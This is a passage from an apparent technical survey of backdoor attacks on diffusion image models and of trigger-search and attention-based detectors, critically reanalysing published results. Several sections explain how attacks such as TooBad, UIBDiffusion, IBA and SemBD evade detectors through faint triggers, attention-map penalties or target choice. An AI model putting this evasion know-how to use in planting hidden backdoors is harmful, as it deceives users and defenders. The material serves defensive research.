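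With a limit of 0.2 (a fifth of the noise's standard deviation) and a 5% poison rate, the triggered images had a mean squared error (MSE) of only 0.003. The model's ordinary images were slightly better than a clean model's (FID 11.8 versus 12.8). A limit of 0.1 also worked.

Such a faint trigger weakens the assumption that triggers differ clearly from ordinary noise. Li and colleagues ran Elijah on one CIFAR-10 model with a limit of 0.2. Elijah recovered a wrong, noisy pattern, which made the model produce black images instead of the target, a hat. They concluded that Elijah fails completely against their attack.

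Elijah clearly failed to reconstruct the trigger, but it may still have detected the backdoor. Its detector flags a model if the pictures made with the recovered pattern are alike and smooth, and black pictures meet both criteria as fully as possible. Li and colleagues judged Elijah by its recovered trigger and the resulting pictures, not by its detection scores, so their test can't show whether it detected the backdoor.

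There is better evidence that the backdoor is hard to remove. In the BackdoorDM benchmark, Elijah's repair had no measurable effect on InviBackdoor. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored model on the full clean CIFAR-10 training set for five epochs, and the MSE was still only 0.007. Clipping, which had stopped BadDiffusion, only raised the MSE from 0.0031 to 0.0035.

One variant of InviBackdoor breaks the assumption that the trigger is always the same. It draws a new trigger for every noise sample from a normal distribution centered on a learned pattern. But the published formula adds this trigger, which has a standard deviation of 1, to noise that also has a standard deviation of 1, so the sum has a variance of 2. The measured variance of clean CIFAR-10 noise is nearly always between 0.9 and 1.1, so a defender could catch this variant by calculating the variance of each sample.

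Another variant attacks inpainting guided by a text instruction, and hides the trigger in the damaged picture rather than in the noise. A small network makes a different trigger for each picture, changing no value by more than 0.04. When the trigger is present, the model produces the target regardless of the instruction.

Elijah cannot find this trigger because the starting noise is the same with or without the attack. Li and colleagues point out that Elijah's search would immediately reach a loss of zero. A more powerful search of the noise wouldn't help. The defender would have to search for changes to the damaged picture instead, and those changes differ from picture to picture.

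### UIBDiffusion: a pattern without a shape

*UIBDiffusion* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) borrows its trigger from attacks on image classifiers. The trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single faint pattern that makes a classifier mislabel almost any picture it is added to. Han and colleagues trained a small network to produce such a pattern and used VillanDiffusion's training method to make it the trigger of a diffusion model.

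The trigger has no recognizable shape, unlike a stop sign or a gray box. Han and colleagues argue that trigger searches fail because the pattern is small and unstructured. They did not test the two properties separately, so their results don't show which one matters.

They ran Elijah on models with seven poison rates:

| Poison rate | Did Elijah detect the backdoor? | ASR after the repair | Change in FID |
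|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no | 100% | −0.98 |
| 10% | no | 100% | +0.15 |
| 20% | no | 100% | +5.72 |
| 30% | no | 100% | +12.59 |
| 50% | no | 100% | +11.56 |
| 70% | no | 100% | +14.85 |
| 90% | no | 100% | +5.09 |

For BadDiffusion, they list a successful detection and an ASR of 0% after the repair at all of these rates. A higher poison rate usually makes a backdoor easier to detect, so the misses at 70% and 90% are surprising. The table shows that Elijah repeatedly missed this kind of trigger, but it has only a yes or no for each rate, which isn't enough to calculate a precise detection rate.

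The last column shows that acting on a wrong trigger can damage the model. For most poison rates above 10%, Elijah's repair left the backdoor intact and made the model's ordinary pictures much worse.

The results for TERD need more care, because one of the column labels is misleading:

| Trigger | Column labeled TPR | Column labeled FPR |
|---|---|---|
| UIBDiffusion | 100% | 0% |
| Gray box or stop sign | 100% | 100% |

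TERD recognized all the clean noise in every test but caught none of the noise with a UIBDiffusion trigger. Han and colleagues describe both columns of their table as rates of correct decisions, one for clean noise and one for triggered noise, so the column labeled FPR appears to be the detection rate on triggered noise. Under the usual meanings of the column labels, the table would instead show that TERD detected UIBDiffusion perfectly and raised a false alarm on every clean sample in the tests with the older triggers.

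A bad reconstruction would produce this result. For attacks of this type, *TERD* blocks a noise sample if it is closer to the recovered trigger than to a pattern of zeros. If the recovered trigger is strong but unrelated to the real one, both clean noise and noise containing the real trigger will almost always be closer to zero. The detector then raises no alarms, which a user could easily mistake for good news.

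### TooBad: limits on size and number

Truong and Le's TooBad attack uses a clean model to find a trigger that already pushes that model's pictures toward the target. Backdoor training then has to change the model less, which is why the attack works at very low poison rates.

To hide the trigger, they impose two limits. No value may be larger than 0.15 in either direction, and at most 20% of the values may differ from zero. They then tested Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion, their own defense, on the full attack and on versions with only one of the limits. Each cell shows the detection accuracy, followed by the true positive rate (TPR):

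| Attack | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | 32% / 15% | 91% / 86% | 100% / 100% |
| TooBad without the size limit | 28% / 10% | 85% / 77% | 100% / 100% |
| TooBad without the limit on the number of values | 13% / 3% | 18% / 12% | 20% / 14% |
| TooBad | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| UIBDiffusion | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The size limit matters much more than the limit on the number of values. PureDiffusion caught every model when the size limit was removed, but only 14% when the limit on the number of values was removed. The optimized trigger therefore hides the backdoor only if it is also faint. This suggests that UIBDiffusion escapes mainly because its trigger is faint, since TooBad's trigger is also optimized and PureDiffusion easily detected the stronger version.

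Both limits have something in common, which is that they shorten the trigger. The length of a trigger δ is

‖δ‖ = √(Σ δ_i²)

With only the size limit, a CIFAR-10 trigger can have a length of at most 0.15 × √3,072, or 8.3. With both limits, only 614 values can differ from zero, so the maximum falls to 0.15 × √614, or 3.7. With only the limit on the number of values, there is no maximum. Detection rates rise with the maximum length, so the experiment can't show whether concentrating a trigger in a few values helps to hide it. That would require comparing sparse and spread-out triggers of the same length.

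A short trigger is hard to find because the randomness left in the network's average output can be larger than the trigger's contribution. Elijah searches that average for half the trigger, which for TooBad has a length of at most 1.9. If the search averages over 100 draws of noise at a time, as in Han and colleagues' test, the random parts don't cancel out completely. They leave a pattern with a length of about √(3,072/100), or 5.5, which is about three times that maximum.

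The search would need about 900 draws before the two were equally long. That is feasible, so part of the problem may be the search budget. But a short trigger is also very close to a pattern of zeros, which satisfies Elijah's search equally well. Elijah starts from a random pattern about 32 away from zero, and to find the trigger it would have to stop 3.7 away from zero instead of continuing all the way there.

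The result for PureDiffusion is surprising because, in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, its two tests together had caught at least 97% of the models with weak triggers. Those triggers were probably stronger than TooBad's.

### Can a detector have an accuracy of 0%?

An accuracy of 0% means a detector got every model wrong. If the test included clean models, the detector must also have flagged all of them.

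The other rows of the table imply that the test included clean models. Accuracy is an average of the TPR and the share of clean models the detector passed, weighted by the number of models of each kind. For VillanDiffusion, TERD's accuracy was 90.76% and its TPR was 86.23%. Even if TERD passed every clean model, clean models would have to make up about a third of the test to raise the accuracy that far above the TPR.

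If TERD had missed every TooBad model in a test with the same clean models, its accuracy should have been about 33%. Truong and Le may have left the clean models out of the tests of TooBad and UIBDiffusion, in which case the accuracy would equal the TPR. They may also have entered zeros wherever the search failed to recover a trigger. It is less likely that all three detectors flagged every clean model and no backdoored ones, because reversing their outputs would then have detected TooBad perfectly.

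*BadRSSD* avoids this ambiguity by reporting results for backdoored and clean cases separately. In its test of TERD on a new attack, TERD detected 7% of the backdoored cases (the TPR) and passed 97% of the clean ones, so it missed most of the backdoored cases but raised few false alarms.

In Truong and Le's results for TooBad, the triggers recovered by all three defenses were at a distance of 40 to 41 from the true trigger. Guessing that there was no trigger would have been much closer, at a distance of at most 3.7.

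The patterns the searches recovered must also have been long. If the distances use the same scale as TooBad's limits, TERD's pattern had a length of at least 36. A pattern this long should have made TERD flag the model, even though the pattern was wrong. Perhaps TERD recovered equally long patterns from the clean models in this test, or the distances are on another scale. The 0% is hard to explain without the patterns recovered from clean models.

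### Two papers disagree about how well the attacks work

A backdoor that barely works leaves little for a defense to find, so the attack's success rate affects how one should read a failed detection. Han and colleagues and Truong and Le report very different success rates for the same attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Type of model and poison rate | Attack | ASR, Han and colleagues | ASR, Truong and Le |
|---|---|---|---|
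| DDPM, 5% | UIBDiffusion | 100% | 16% |
| DDPM, 5% | VillanDiffusion | 56% | 38% |
| Score-based, 50% | UIBDiffusion | 12% | 65% |
| Score-based, 70% | UIBDiffusion | 29% | 69% |

At a 5% poison rate on a DDPM model, the two papers differ on which attack is better, even though their training settings were nearly the same, including 50 epochs, the same learning rate and the same batch size. A stricter definition of success can't explain the difference in results, because the generated images must have been very different. UIBDiffusion's average structural similarity to the target was 0.98 in Han and colleagues' test and 0.17 in Truong and Le's.

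The trigger's strength is a more likely cause. Truong and Le generated their own UIBDiffusion trigger from the published instructions. In Han and colleagues' experiments, a stronger version of the trigger worked at lower poison rates, and a perturbation made with an older method had an ASR of only 44%. A small difference in how the two teams generated or scaled the trigger could therefore have had a large effect.

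Each team found that its own attack was the best, and each had more reason to tune its own attack than a competitor's. But uneven tuning can't be the whole explanation, because on score-based models Truong and Le got much higher success rates for UIBDiffusion than its inventors did. The two papers probably define success differently for these models, since at a 70% poison rate Truong and Le report more than twice the ASR but also more than four times the MSE.

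If the UIBDiffusion models in Truong and Le's detection test worked only 16% of the time, their 0% detection rate would be less impressive. This doubt doesn't apply to TooBad's 0% detection rate, because TooBad had an ASR of 98% at the same poison rate. But only Truong and Le, who invented TooBad, have reported tests of it, while both they and UIBDiffusion's inventors found that UIBDiffusion escapes Elijah and TERD. The UIBDiffusion finding is therefore better supported, since Truong and Le had no reason to make a competing attack look hard to detect.

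### How well could someone who knew the trigger do?

All of these results concern defenders who must first find the trigger. They do not show whether triggered noise is hard to recognize for someone who already knows the trigger. Truong and Le do not calculate this, but their published limits make the calculation possible.

In the earlier example of a 14-by-14 patch, the defender added up the values that the trigger changes. For any known trigger δ, the best test weights each value of the noise sample x by the trigger's value there:

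s = (δ · x)/‖δ‖

As with the patch, the trigger shifts only the mean of the result, here from 0 to ‖δ‖, and the standard deviation stays at 1. With a threshold halfway between the two means, the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on clean and triggered samples) is Φ(‖δ‖/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

TooBad's trigger has a length of at most 3.7, so the balanced accuracy can be as high as Φ(1.86), or about 97%. The same calculation for other limits on a CIFAR-10 model gives:

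| Trigger | Maximum length | Best balanced accuracy at that length |
|---|---|---|
| TooBad | 3.7 | 97% |
| InviBackdoor, limit of 0.1 | 5.5 | 99.7% |
| TooBad without the limit on the number of values | 8.3 | over 99.99% |
| InviBackdoor, limit of 0.2 | 11.1 | over 99.99% |

These are upper limits, because a trigger may not use its full allowance, but they show that the noise can be distinguishable from clean noise. With the right trigger, TERD's input test is equivalent to this one and could reach the same accuracy, but the defenses fail because their search does not find that trigger.

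Even at 97% accuracy, about three in four alarms would be false if only 1% of the noise samples contained the trigger. A website could do better if it received several samples from the same suspicious source and averaged them. The average of four samples varies half as much as a single sample, so the separation doubles to 7.4 standard deviations, and only about one decision in 10,000 would be wrong.

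Larger pictures would also help the defender. A trigger that changes each value by a tiny amount becomes easier to recognize as the number of values grows, because each value adds evidence. With TooBad's limits, a trigger for a color picture of 256 by 256 pixels could have a length of almost 30, and a defender who knew the trigger would rarely make a mistake. An attacker would need stricter limits to stay hidden on larger models.

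### The model has to recognize the trigger too

The backdoored model is a kind of detector that produces the target when it detects the trigger in a noise sample. Training can't make it more accurate than the best possible test for the trigger, so a trigger can't be arbitrarily faint and still work reliably.

This allows a check on TooBad's results that Truong and Le did not make. At a 5% poison rate, the attack has an ASR of 98%. For a trigger of length 3.7, any test that catches 98% of the triggered samples must also flag at least Φ(2.05 − 3.72), or about 5%, of the clean ones. A TooBad model that stayed within the published limits would therefore produce the hat in at least about one in 20 ordinary pictures. At a 10% poison rate, where the ASR is 99%, the minimum would be about one in 12.

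Such a model would be easy to catch without a trigger search, because a user who generated 100 ordinary pictures would have a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one hat. But Truong and Le report that TooBad's ordinary pictures had a better FID than those of the competing attacks, which would be surprising if so many of them were hats. The model may therefore have received a stronger trigger than the published limits suggest, for example because the program rescaled the trigger before adding it to the noise. In that case, someone who knew the trigger could recognize it with more than 97% accuracy.

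The same check shows that UIBDiffusion's published measurements should be read with care. Han and colleagues report that the trigger changes a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of only 1.8. If they had added it to the noise at that strength, a model with an ASR of 99% would also produce the target from at least 70% of clean noise samples. Their models produced good ordinary images, so the trigger must have been considerably stronger in the noise than in the images where they measured it.

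Attackers thus face a trade-off. A stronger trigger is easier for a search to find, while a very faint one either fails often or makes the target appear in ordinary pictures. Researchers could measure where TooBad falls in this trade-off by reporting the trigger's length as the network receives it and counting how often the target appears without the trigger.

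## How do attention-based detectors work, and which attacks avoid them?

A text trigger leaves the starting noise unchanged, so searching the noise can't reveal it. But the prompt passes through the cross-attention layers, where a trigger that dominates the image may also disturb the attention maps of the other words. Attention-based detectors check for this disturbance. The first ones did well against two early attacks but missed several later ones, including some not designed to avoid them.

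### When every word has the same map

In an ordinary picture of a dog on a beach, the attention maps for "dog" and "beach" are bright in different places. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) noticed in *T2IShield* that a trigger can make the maps for all the words look alike, which they named the assimilation phenomenon. Their explanation is that the trigger must suppress the other words to produce its target.

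The network computes a new map for every token at every denoising step. T2IShield averages each token's maps over all T steps (50 in the experiments):

M⁽ⁱ⁾ = (1/T) Σ_t M_t⁽ⁱ⁾

where M_t⁽ⁱ⁾ is the map for token i at step t. A prompt with L tokens therefore gives L averaged maps. T2IShield's simpler test, Frobenius norm threshold truncation (FTT), measures how much these maps differ from one another:

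F = (1/L) Σ_i ‖M⁽ⁱ⁾ − M̄‖

Here M̄ is the average of the L maps, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. FTT flags a prompt if F is below 2.5.

Suppose that a picture has only four locations and the prompt has two words. (The rest of the attention goes to the markers at the start and end of the prompt.)

| Prompt | Map for "dog" | Map for "beach" | F |
|---|---|---|---|
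| Clean | 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Triggered, identical maps | 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 | 0 |
| Triggered, same shape but different strength | 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.17 |

In the clean case, the average map is 0.3 everywhere, and each word's map is 0.2 away from it at all four locations. Each distance is √(4 × 0.2²) = 0.4, so F is also 0.4. A threshold of 0.3 would catch both triggered prompts, but the last one's F is closer to the clean prompt's. Wang and colleagues saw this difference between real attacks. Rickrolling's triggers made the maps match in both shape and strength, while VillanDiffusion's made them match mainly in shape.

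Covariance discriminant analysis (CDA), the second test, keeps more detail. It compresses each averaged map to a list of 20 numbers S_i and computes their covariance matrix:

C = (1/(L − 1)) Σ_i (S_i − S̄)(S_i − S̄)ᵀ

The matrix C records which features of the maps vary together from word to word. CDA takes the matrix logarithm of C, which makes such matrices easier to compare, and passes the result to a linear classifier. The classifier was trained on 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts, so CDA needs examples of known attacks.

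The tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two attacks, Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion. The triggers and targets differed from those in the training data. F1 combines the true positive rate (TPR) with precision, the share of alarms that are correct: F1 = 2 × precision × TPR/(precision + TPR).

| Test | Attack | Precision | TPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTT | Rickrolling | 92.5% | 97.8% | 95.0% |
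| FTT | VillanDiffusion | 66.1% | 95.8% | 78.0% |
| CDA | Rickrolling | 96.6% | 85.8% | 90.8% |
| CDA | VillanDiffusion | 80.2% | 95.0% | 86.9% |

The low precision figures for VillanDiffusion understate a serious problem with false alarms. If half the prompts in each test were clean, as in the test set overall, FTT must have flagged about 49% of the clean prompts on the VillanDiffusion models but only 8% on the Rickrolling models. CDA would have flagged about 23% of the clean prompts on the VillanDiffusion models. The threshold was the same for both attacks, so clean prompts must have produced different maps on the two sets of models. One likely cause is that VillanDiffusion fine-tunes the denoising network, in this case on pictures of faces, while Rickrolling leaves that network unchanged.

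### From an alarm to a repair

After T2IShield flags a prompt, it tries to find the trigger by cutting the prompt in half. It generates a picture from the first half and checks whether the result still resembles the original. If it doesn't, T2IShield tries the second half. It keeps halving until one token remains. With CLIP as the measure of resemblance, this search had an F1 of 86.4%. It took about 39 seconds per prompt, compared with a few hundredths of a second or less for either detector.

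The last stage edits the model so that the trigger has the same effect as an empty prompt. ReFACT, which edits the text encoder, lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 97% to 1% and raised the CLIP similarity between triggered and clean pictures from 0.52 to 0.85. Another method, UCE, also looked successful by ASR alone, which fell to 20%, but the similarity rose only from 0.52 to 0.53 because UCE had often replaced the target with another wrong picture. Even ReFACT's result is uncertain, because utility fell to zero in BackdoorDM's run of T2IShield.

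The halving search also depends on a single token activating the backdoor. If neither half of a prompt reproduces the target, T2IShield treats the detection as a false alarm. It could therefore correctly flag a prompt whose trigger is a whole sentence, then wrongly clear it.

### Following attention from step to step

Averaging over all 50 steps discards the order in which the maps change. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DAA, a detector that uses this order. The same four researchers created T2IShield.

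DAA tracks attention to the marker that the text encoder adds at the end of every prompt. This marker summarizes the whole prompt. With a clean prompt, attention shifts from the marker to the individual words early in the process, so the marker's attention map changes faster than the average map. With a triggered prompt, this shift is slower. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the model has learned to produce one specific pattern.

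The simpler version, DAA-I, measures how far each token's map moves between steps:

ΔI_i(t) = ‖M_i(t+1) − M_i(t)‖

DAA-I then subtracts the other tokens' average movement from the end marker's movement and adds up the differences over three early steps. If the end marker's map moves by 0.010 per step and the others move by an average of 0.008, the score is 3 × (0.010 − 0.008) = 0.006. This is above the threshold of 0.00048, so the prompt passes. If a trigger reduces the end marker's movement to 0.006 per step, the score becomes 3 × (0.006 − 0.008) = −0.006, and DAA-I flags the prompt.

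DAA-S takes into account that the maps influence one another. It represents each token by a single number x_i and lets these numbers change according to

dx_i/dt = γ_i x_i + c Σ_j W_ij (x_j − x_i)

The first term shrinks each number toward zero, ten times as fast for the end marker (γ = −10) as for the other tokens (γ = −1). The second term pulls the numbers of similar tokens toward each other, because the weight W_ij is larger when the maps of tokens i and j are more alike. The constant c, set to 1, controls the strength of this pull. DAA-S then compares the end marker's change with the average, as DAA-I does.

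Both versions need only the first few denoising steps, so a website could block a suspicious prompt before finishing the image. A check took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds in total, compared with 3.2 seconds for FTT, which needs all 50 steps.

Wang and colleagues tested five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4. One of them was IBA, which they had designed themselves to evade T2IShield. They made each clean prompt by removing the trigger from a triggered one and excluded prompts on which the attack had failed. Each cell shows F1, followed by AUROC:

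| Detector | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | EvilEdit | BadT2I | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTT | 97% / 100% | 80% / 89% | 8% / 57% | 22% / 60% | 1% / 94% |
| CDA | 98% / 100% | 88% / 96% | 2% / 64% | 0% / 50% | 0% / 81% |
| DAA-I | 96% / 98% | 95% / 99% | 75% / 78% | 50% / 60% | 57% / 95% |
| DAA-S | 99% / 100% | 97% / 99% | 75% / 80% | 60% / 61% | 67% / 98% |

DAA-S had an average F1 of 79% over the five attacks, compared with 42% for FTT. These scores exaggerate the improvement because DAA's thresholds came from training examples of all five attacks, while FTT kept its old threshold of 2.5 and CDA kept its old classifier. The gap in AUROC is much smaller, 88% against 80%.

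F1 is also a poor guide here because a detector that flagged every prompt would get an F1 of 67% in a test with equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts. DAA-S does no better than that on BadT2I or IBA. On BadT2I, its AUROC is 61%, so it can hardly tell triggered prompts from clean ones. On IBA, its AUROC is 98%, so its scores separate the two almost perfectly, and a threshold chosen for that attack would do far better.

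DAA works best on long prompts. Against the Rickrolling attack, F1 and AUROC were close to 100% for prompts longer than 60 tokens, perhaps because the trigger has to override more words. DAA-S stayed above 90% when the researchers moved the backdoored text encoder to two other versions of Stable Diffusion without retraining the detector.

They also tried an adaptive attack on DAA, a version of EvilEdit that leaves the end marker out of its edit. The ASR fell from 80% to 56%. Among the attacks that still worked, DAA-I's AUROC fell from 79% to 74% and DAA-S's from 86% to 83%. The change thus made the attack much less successful and only slightly harder to detect. But this attack only leaves out one token and doesn't optimize against the detector's score directly. An attacker could also train a backdoor to keep the end marker's movement normal, and the experiment didn't test DAA against that.

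### Why the signal depends on the target

Assimilation is a side effect of some backdoors, and it depends partly on what the attacker wants the model to draw. The attention maps in the BackdoorDM paper show assimilation for a backdoor that produces a fixed image but not for EvilEdit's object swap, probably because the other words in the prompt don't affect a fixed image. If EvilEdit turns a "beautiful cat" on a sofa into a gun on a sofa, the word "sofa" still has to produce a sofa, so it can keep its own attention map.

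T2IShield also misses backdoors that target a style, according to the paper on CBACT2I. An oil painting of a dog on a beach still has the dog and the beach in their usual places, so each word can keep its own attention map. CBACT2I splits a backdoor between the text encoder and the denoising network, so it works only when a user combines the two altered parts.

Two attack papers measured how often T2IShield flags different attacks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, introduced IBA, and *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* introduced SemBD. The first row shows the false alarms on an unaltered model:

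| Prompts | FTT, IBA paper | CDA, IBA paper | FTT, SemBD paper | CDA, SemBD paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, unaltered model | 9.6% | 6.3% | 11.4% | 5.4% |
| Rickrolling | 88.8% | 78.8% | 83.7% | 69.9% |
| VillanDiffusion | 96.8% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 68.5% |
| BadT2I | 10.0% | 6.0% | 13.6% | 7.4% |
| EvilEdit | 4.0% | 1.0% | 35.2% | 10.8% |
| IBA | 3.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| SemBD | not tested | not tested | 25.8% | 2.0% |

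In both tests, T2IShield flagged BadT2I's prompts about as often as ordinary ones. BadT2I appeared a year before T2IShield, so it can't have been designed in response. T2IShield was built and first tested on the two attacks in the table that produce the strongest signal. The results for EvilEdit differ more between the papers. FTT caught 4% of the prompts in one and 35% in the other. The choice of trigger and target and the change from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 1.5 may explain the difference.

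An experiment with SemBD isolates the effect of the target more directly. SemBD usually targets a scene with several related things in it. When the researchers replaced the scene with a single object and kept the attack method the same, FTT's detection rate rose from 26% to 100% and CDA's from 2% to 98%. SemBD therefore avoids detection by T2IShield mostly because of its choice of target.

The detection rates alone make T2IShield look better than it was in that experiment. FTT's accuracy was 80% and CDA's was 88%. If half the prompts were clean, FTT also flagged about 39% of the clean ones and CDA 22%. Against IBA with single-object targets in the same experiment, FTT caught 99% of the triggered prompts, but its accuracy was only 54%. By the same calculation, it flagged about 91% of the clean prompts, so its alarms barely distinguished triggered prompts from clean ones. CDA's result here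 is more convincing, with a detection rate of 94% and an accuracy of 83%.

This gives an attacker an easy way around T2IShield. A backdoor that produces a particular forbidden image may have to leave a strong attention signal, but one that swaps an object, changes a style or adds a busy scene may leave little signal for T2IShield to detect.

### IBA: training the maps to look normal

IBA, also called Trigger without Trace, was the first of these attacks to target the attention signal deliberately. Its trigger is a rare sentence structure rather than a word. For example, "His dog in the yard barked at the man" activates the backdoor because of its grammar, so other sentences with the same structure would too.

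During training, Zhang and colleagues penalize differences between the attention maps of clean and triggered prompts, comparing the maps' covariance matrices much as CDA does. They first tried to train against FTT's score, but the training had trouble converging. They suggest this was partly because a single number per prompt contains too little information.

Adding the penalty cut the share of triggered prompts that FTT caught from nearly all to almost none, and the backdoor still worked nearly every time. In the final comparison, IBA had an ASR of 97.5%, and FTT and CDA flagged its prompts less often than they flagged clean prompts on an unaltered model. The quality of ordinary images fell only slightly, with an FID of 20.8 compared with 19.1 for the unaltered model.

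The DAA paper's results suggest that this success depended on FTT's threshold. FTT's F1 on IBA was only 1%, but its AUROC was 94%. The high AUROC means that triggered prompts usually still had a lower F than clean prompts, as the assimilation phenomenon predicts, even though IBA had raised their F above the threshold of 2.5. A defender who adjusted the threshold to the kind of prompt might have caught most of the triggers.

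Some detectors, such as UFID, rely on the tendency of a triggered prompt to give the same picture after small changes to its wording. IBA removes this regularity too. Zhang and colleagues made their clean training examples by adding, deleting or swapping words in triggered sentences, so the model learned to respond only to the exact structure. A website could therefore probably disable the backdoor, without having to detect it, by rephrasing every prompt, although rephrasing can also degrade ordinary pictures.

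Later researchers had trouble reproducing IBA's quality. The SemBD paper reports an ASR of 66% and an FID of 49 for IBA, about twice the unaltered model's FID. When a defense fails against a model this damaged, the damage may be part of the reason.

### SemBD: spreading attention over a scene

SemBD's trigger is a combination of a subject, an action, an object and a setting, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. The attack worked on all 100 test prompts, which expressed this combination in new wording.

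SemBD removes two regularities, the fixed wording of the trigger and the single object in the target. Because the target contains several objects, different words can attend to different parts of the picture. CDA flagged 2% of SemBD's prompts, less than its false alarm rate. FTT flagged 26%, compared with 11% of clean prompts, so the attack weakened the signal but did not eliminate it.

A trigger based on meaning has an unclear boundary, and similar prompts can activate it by accident. At first, 78% of prompts that contained only part of the idea activated the backdoor on Stable Diffusion 1.5. After the researchers trained the model to ignore incomplete versions, the share fell to 3%. The remaining failures were concentrated in prompts that were close to the trigger:

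| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| Subject missing | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| Action missing | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Object missing | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Setting missing | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Similar idea | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These accidents are a weakness that attention maps don't reveal. If a user of the Stable Diffusion XL model described something chasing a butterfly in a garden, without mentioning a cat, they would get the attacker's picture more than a third of the time. People would soon notice if the trigger were a common scene. An attacker can reduce this risk by choosing an unusual scene, but then fewer people will activate the backdoor by chance.

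### BadBlocks and Hydra: keeping the change local

BadBlocks retrains only selected blocks of the denoising network, which avoids the usual disturbance throughout the network. If a detector averages attention maps from many layers, the normal maps can hide the few that have changed.

Each Hydra trigger is a rare word that redirects one particular concept, so a trigger for sunglasses has no effect on a prompt about a dog. Wang and colleagues included training examples in which a trigger appears in an ordinary prompt and the picture stays the same. They also searched for triggers that disturb other concepts as little as possible. Their aim was to let hundreds of backdoors coexist in one model, not to escape detectors. But because a trigger leaves the rest of the prompt alone, the other words' attention maps are also unlikely to come to resemble the trigger's.

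They ran T2IShield and DAA on Hydra with the detectors' default settings and measured F1:

| Detector | LAION | COCO | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTT | 8.2% | 9.3% | 15.5% |
| CDA | 16.6% | 21.9% | 32.1% |
| DAA-I | 30.8% | 31.5% | 66.2% |
| DAA-S | 20.4% | 21.9% | 46.4% |

None of these F1 scores exceeds the 67% that a detector would get by flagging every prompt in a balanced test. If the test was balanced and FTT had its usual false positive rate of about 10%, its F1 of 8.2% on LAION would mean it caught only about 5% of the triggered prompts.

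The scores show that the published settings don't work on Hydra, but its attention maps could still be abnormal. FTT had an equally poor F1 on IBA despite an AUROC of 94%, so an AUROC for Hydra would help show whether they are. The captions may help explain the higher scores on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues generated them automatically from category labels, so they may be short or repetitive, which could affect the maps with or without a trigger. Without false positive rates for each dataset, it isn't clear whether DAA-I detected more triggers on ImageNet or just flagged more prompts overall.

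### Probing attention instead of reading it

An attacker who knows which maps a detector examines can train a backdoor to make those maps look ordinary. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, therefore disturb the attention layers and measure how the model responds. Their detector, SET, multiplies the attention scores by a factor λ before the softmax:

R(λ) = softmax(λQKᵀ/√d)V

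With λ = 1, R(λ) is the normal output. A smaller λ spreads attention more evenly over the tokens, and a larger one concentrates it on the token that already receives the most. SET records the mean squared difference between R(λ) and R(1) for five values of λ, from 0.2 to 20, in several layers and over the first five denoising steps.

For example, suppose that a location divides its attention between two tokens. In a clean prompt, the first token's score is ahead by 1. In a triggered prompt, the trigger is ahead by 5:

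| Prompt | Leading token's normal share | With λ = 0.2 | With λ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, lead of 1 | 73% | 55% | 99.9% |
| Triggered, lead of 5 | 99.3% | 73% | 100% |

When λ is 7, the clean prompt's share rises by 27 points, but the triggered prompt's share hardly changes because it was already near 100%. When λ is 0.2, the triggered prompt's share changes by 26 points, compared with 18 for the clean prompt. Testing values of λ both above and below 1 therefore provides more information than testing only one kind.

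Real backdoors don't all respond in the same direction, so SET learns only what clean prompts look like. A small network g converts each prompt's measurements f into a point, and training tries to fit the points for 1,000 clean prompts into a small sphere with center c and radius R. It minimizes

R² + (1/(νN)) Σ_i max(0, ‖g(f_i) − c‖² − R²)

where N is the number of clean prompts. The first term favors a small sphere, the second penalizes points outside it, and ν controls how many may stay outside. SET flags any new prompt whose point falls outside the sphere. Unlike CDA, it needs no examples of triggered prompts.

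Li and colleagues also argue mathematically that, for λ close to 1, the average response is approximately Γ(λ − 1)², where Γ measures how sensitive the attention layer is to scaling. If Γ differs between clean and triggered prompts, scaling can distinguish them on average. But they assume this difference and don't show that a backdoor must cause one. Their proof also applies only near λ = 1, while the detector uses factors as far away as 20.

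### How well does scaling work on the stealthy attacks?

SET had an average AUROC of 95.1% over five attacks, compared with 86.0% for DAA-S, the next best detector. It scored 92.9% on IBA and 83.4% on EvilEdit, the two attacks that gave the older detectors the most trouble. The older detectors' scores in this test, however, often disagree with those in the DAA paper. Each cell shows the AUROC from the DAA paper, followed by the one from Li and colleagues:

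| Detector | EvilEdit | BadT2I | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTT | 57% / 36% | 60% / 72% | 94% / 41% |
| CDA | 64% / 45% | 50% / 99.8% | 81% / 5.5% |
| DAA-I | 78% / 79% | 60% / 88% | 95% / 72% |
| DAA-S | 80% / 77% | 61% / 97% | 98% / 78% |
| SET | not tested / 83% | not tested / 99.9% | not tested / 93% |

On IBA, DAA-S scored higher in the paper that introduced it than SET did in the later test, so these results don't establish that scaling is better. CDA's AUROC of 5.5% means that it nearly always rated a triggered prompt as less suspicious than a clean one. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 94.5%, higher than SET's. A defender who didn't know the attack would have no reason to reverse them, but the attention maps of triggered and clean prompts clearly differed.

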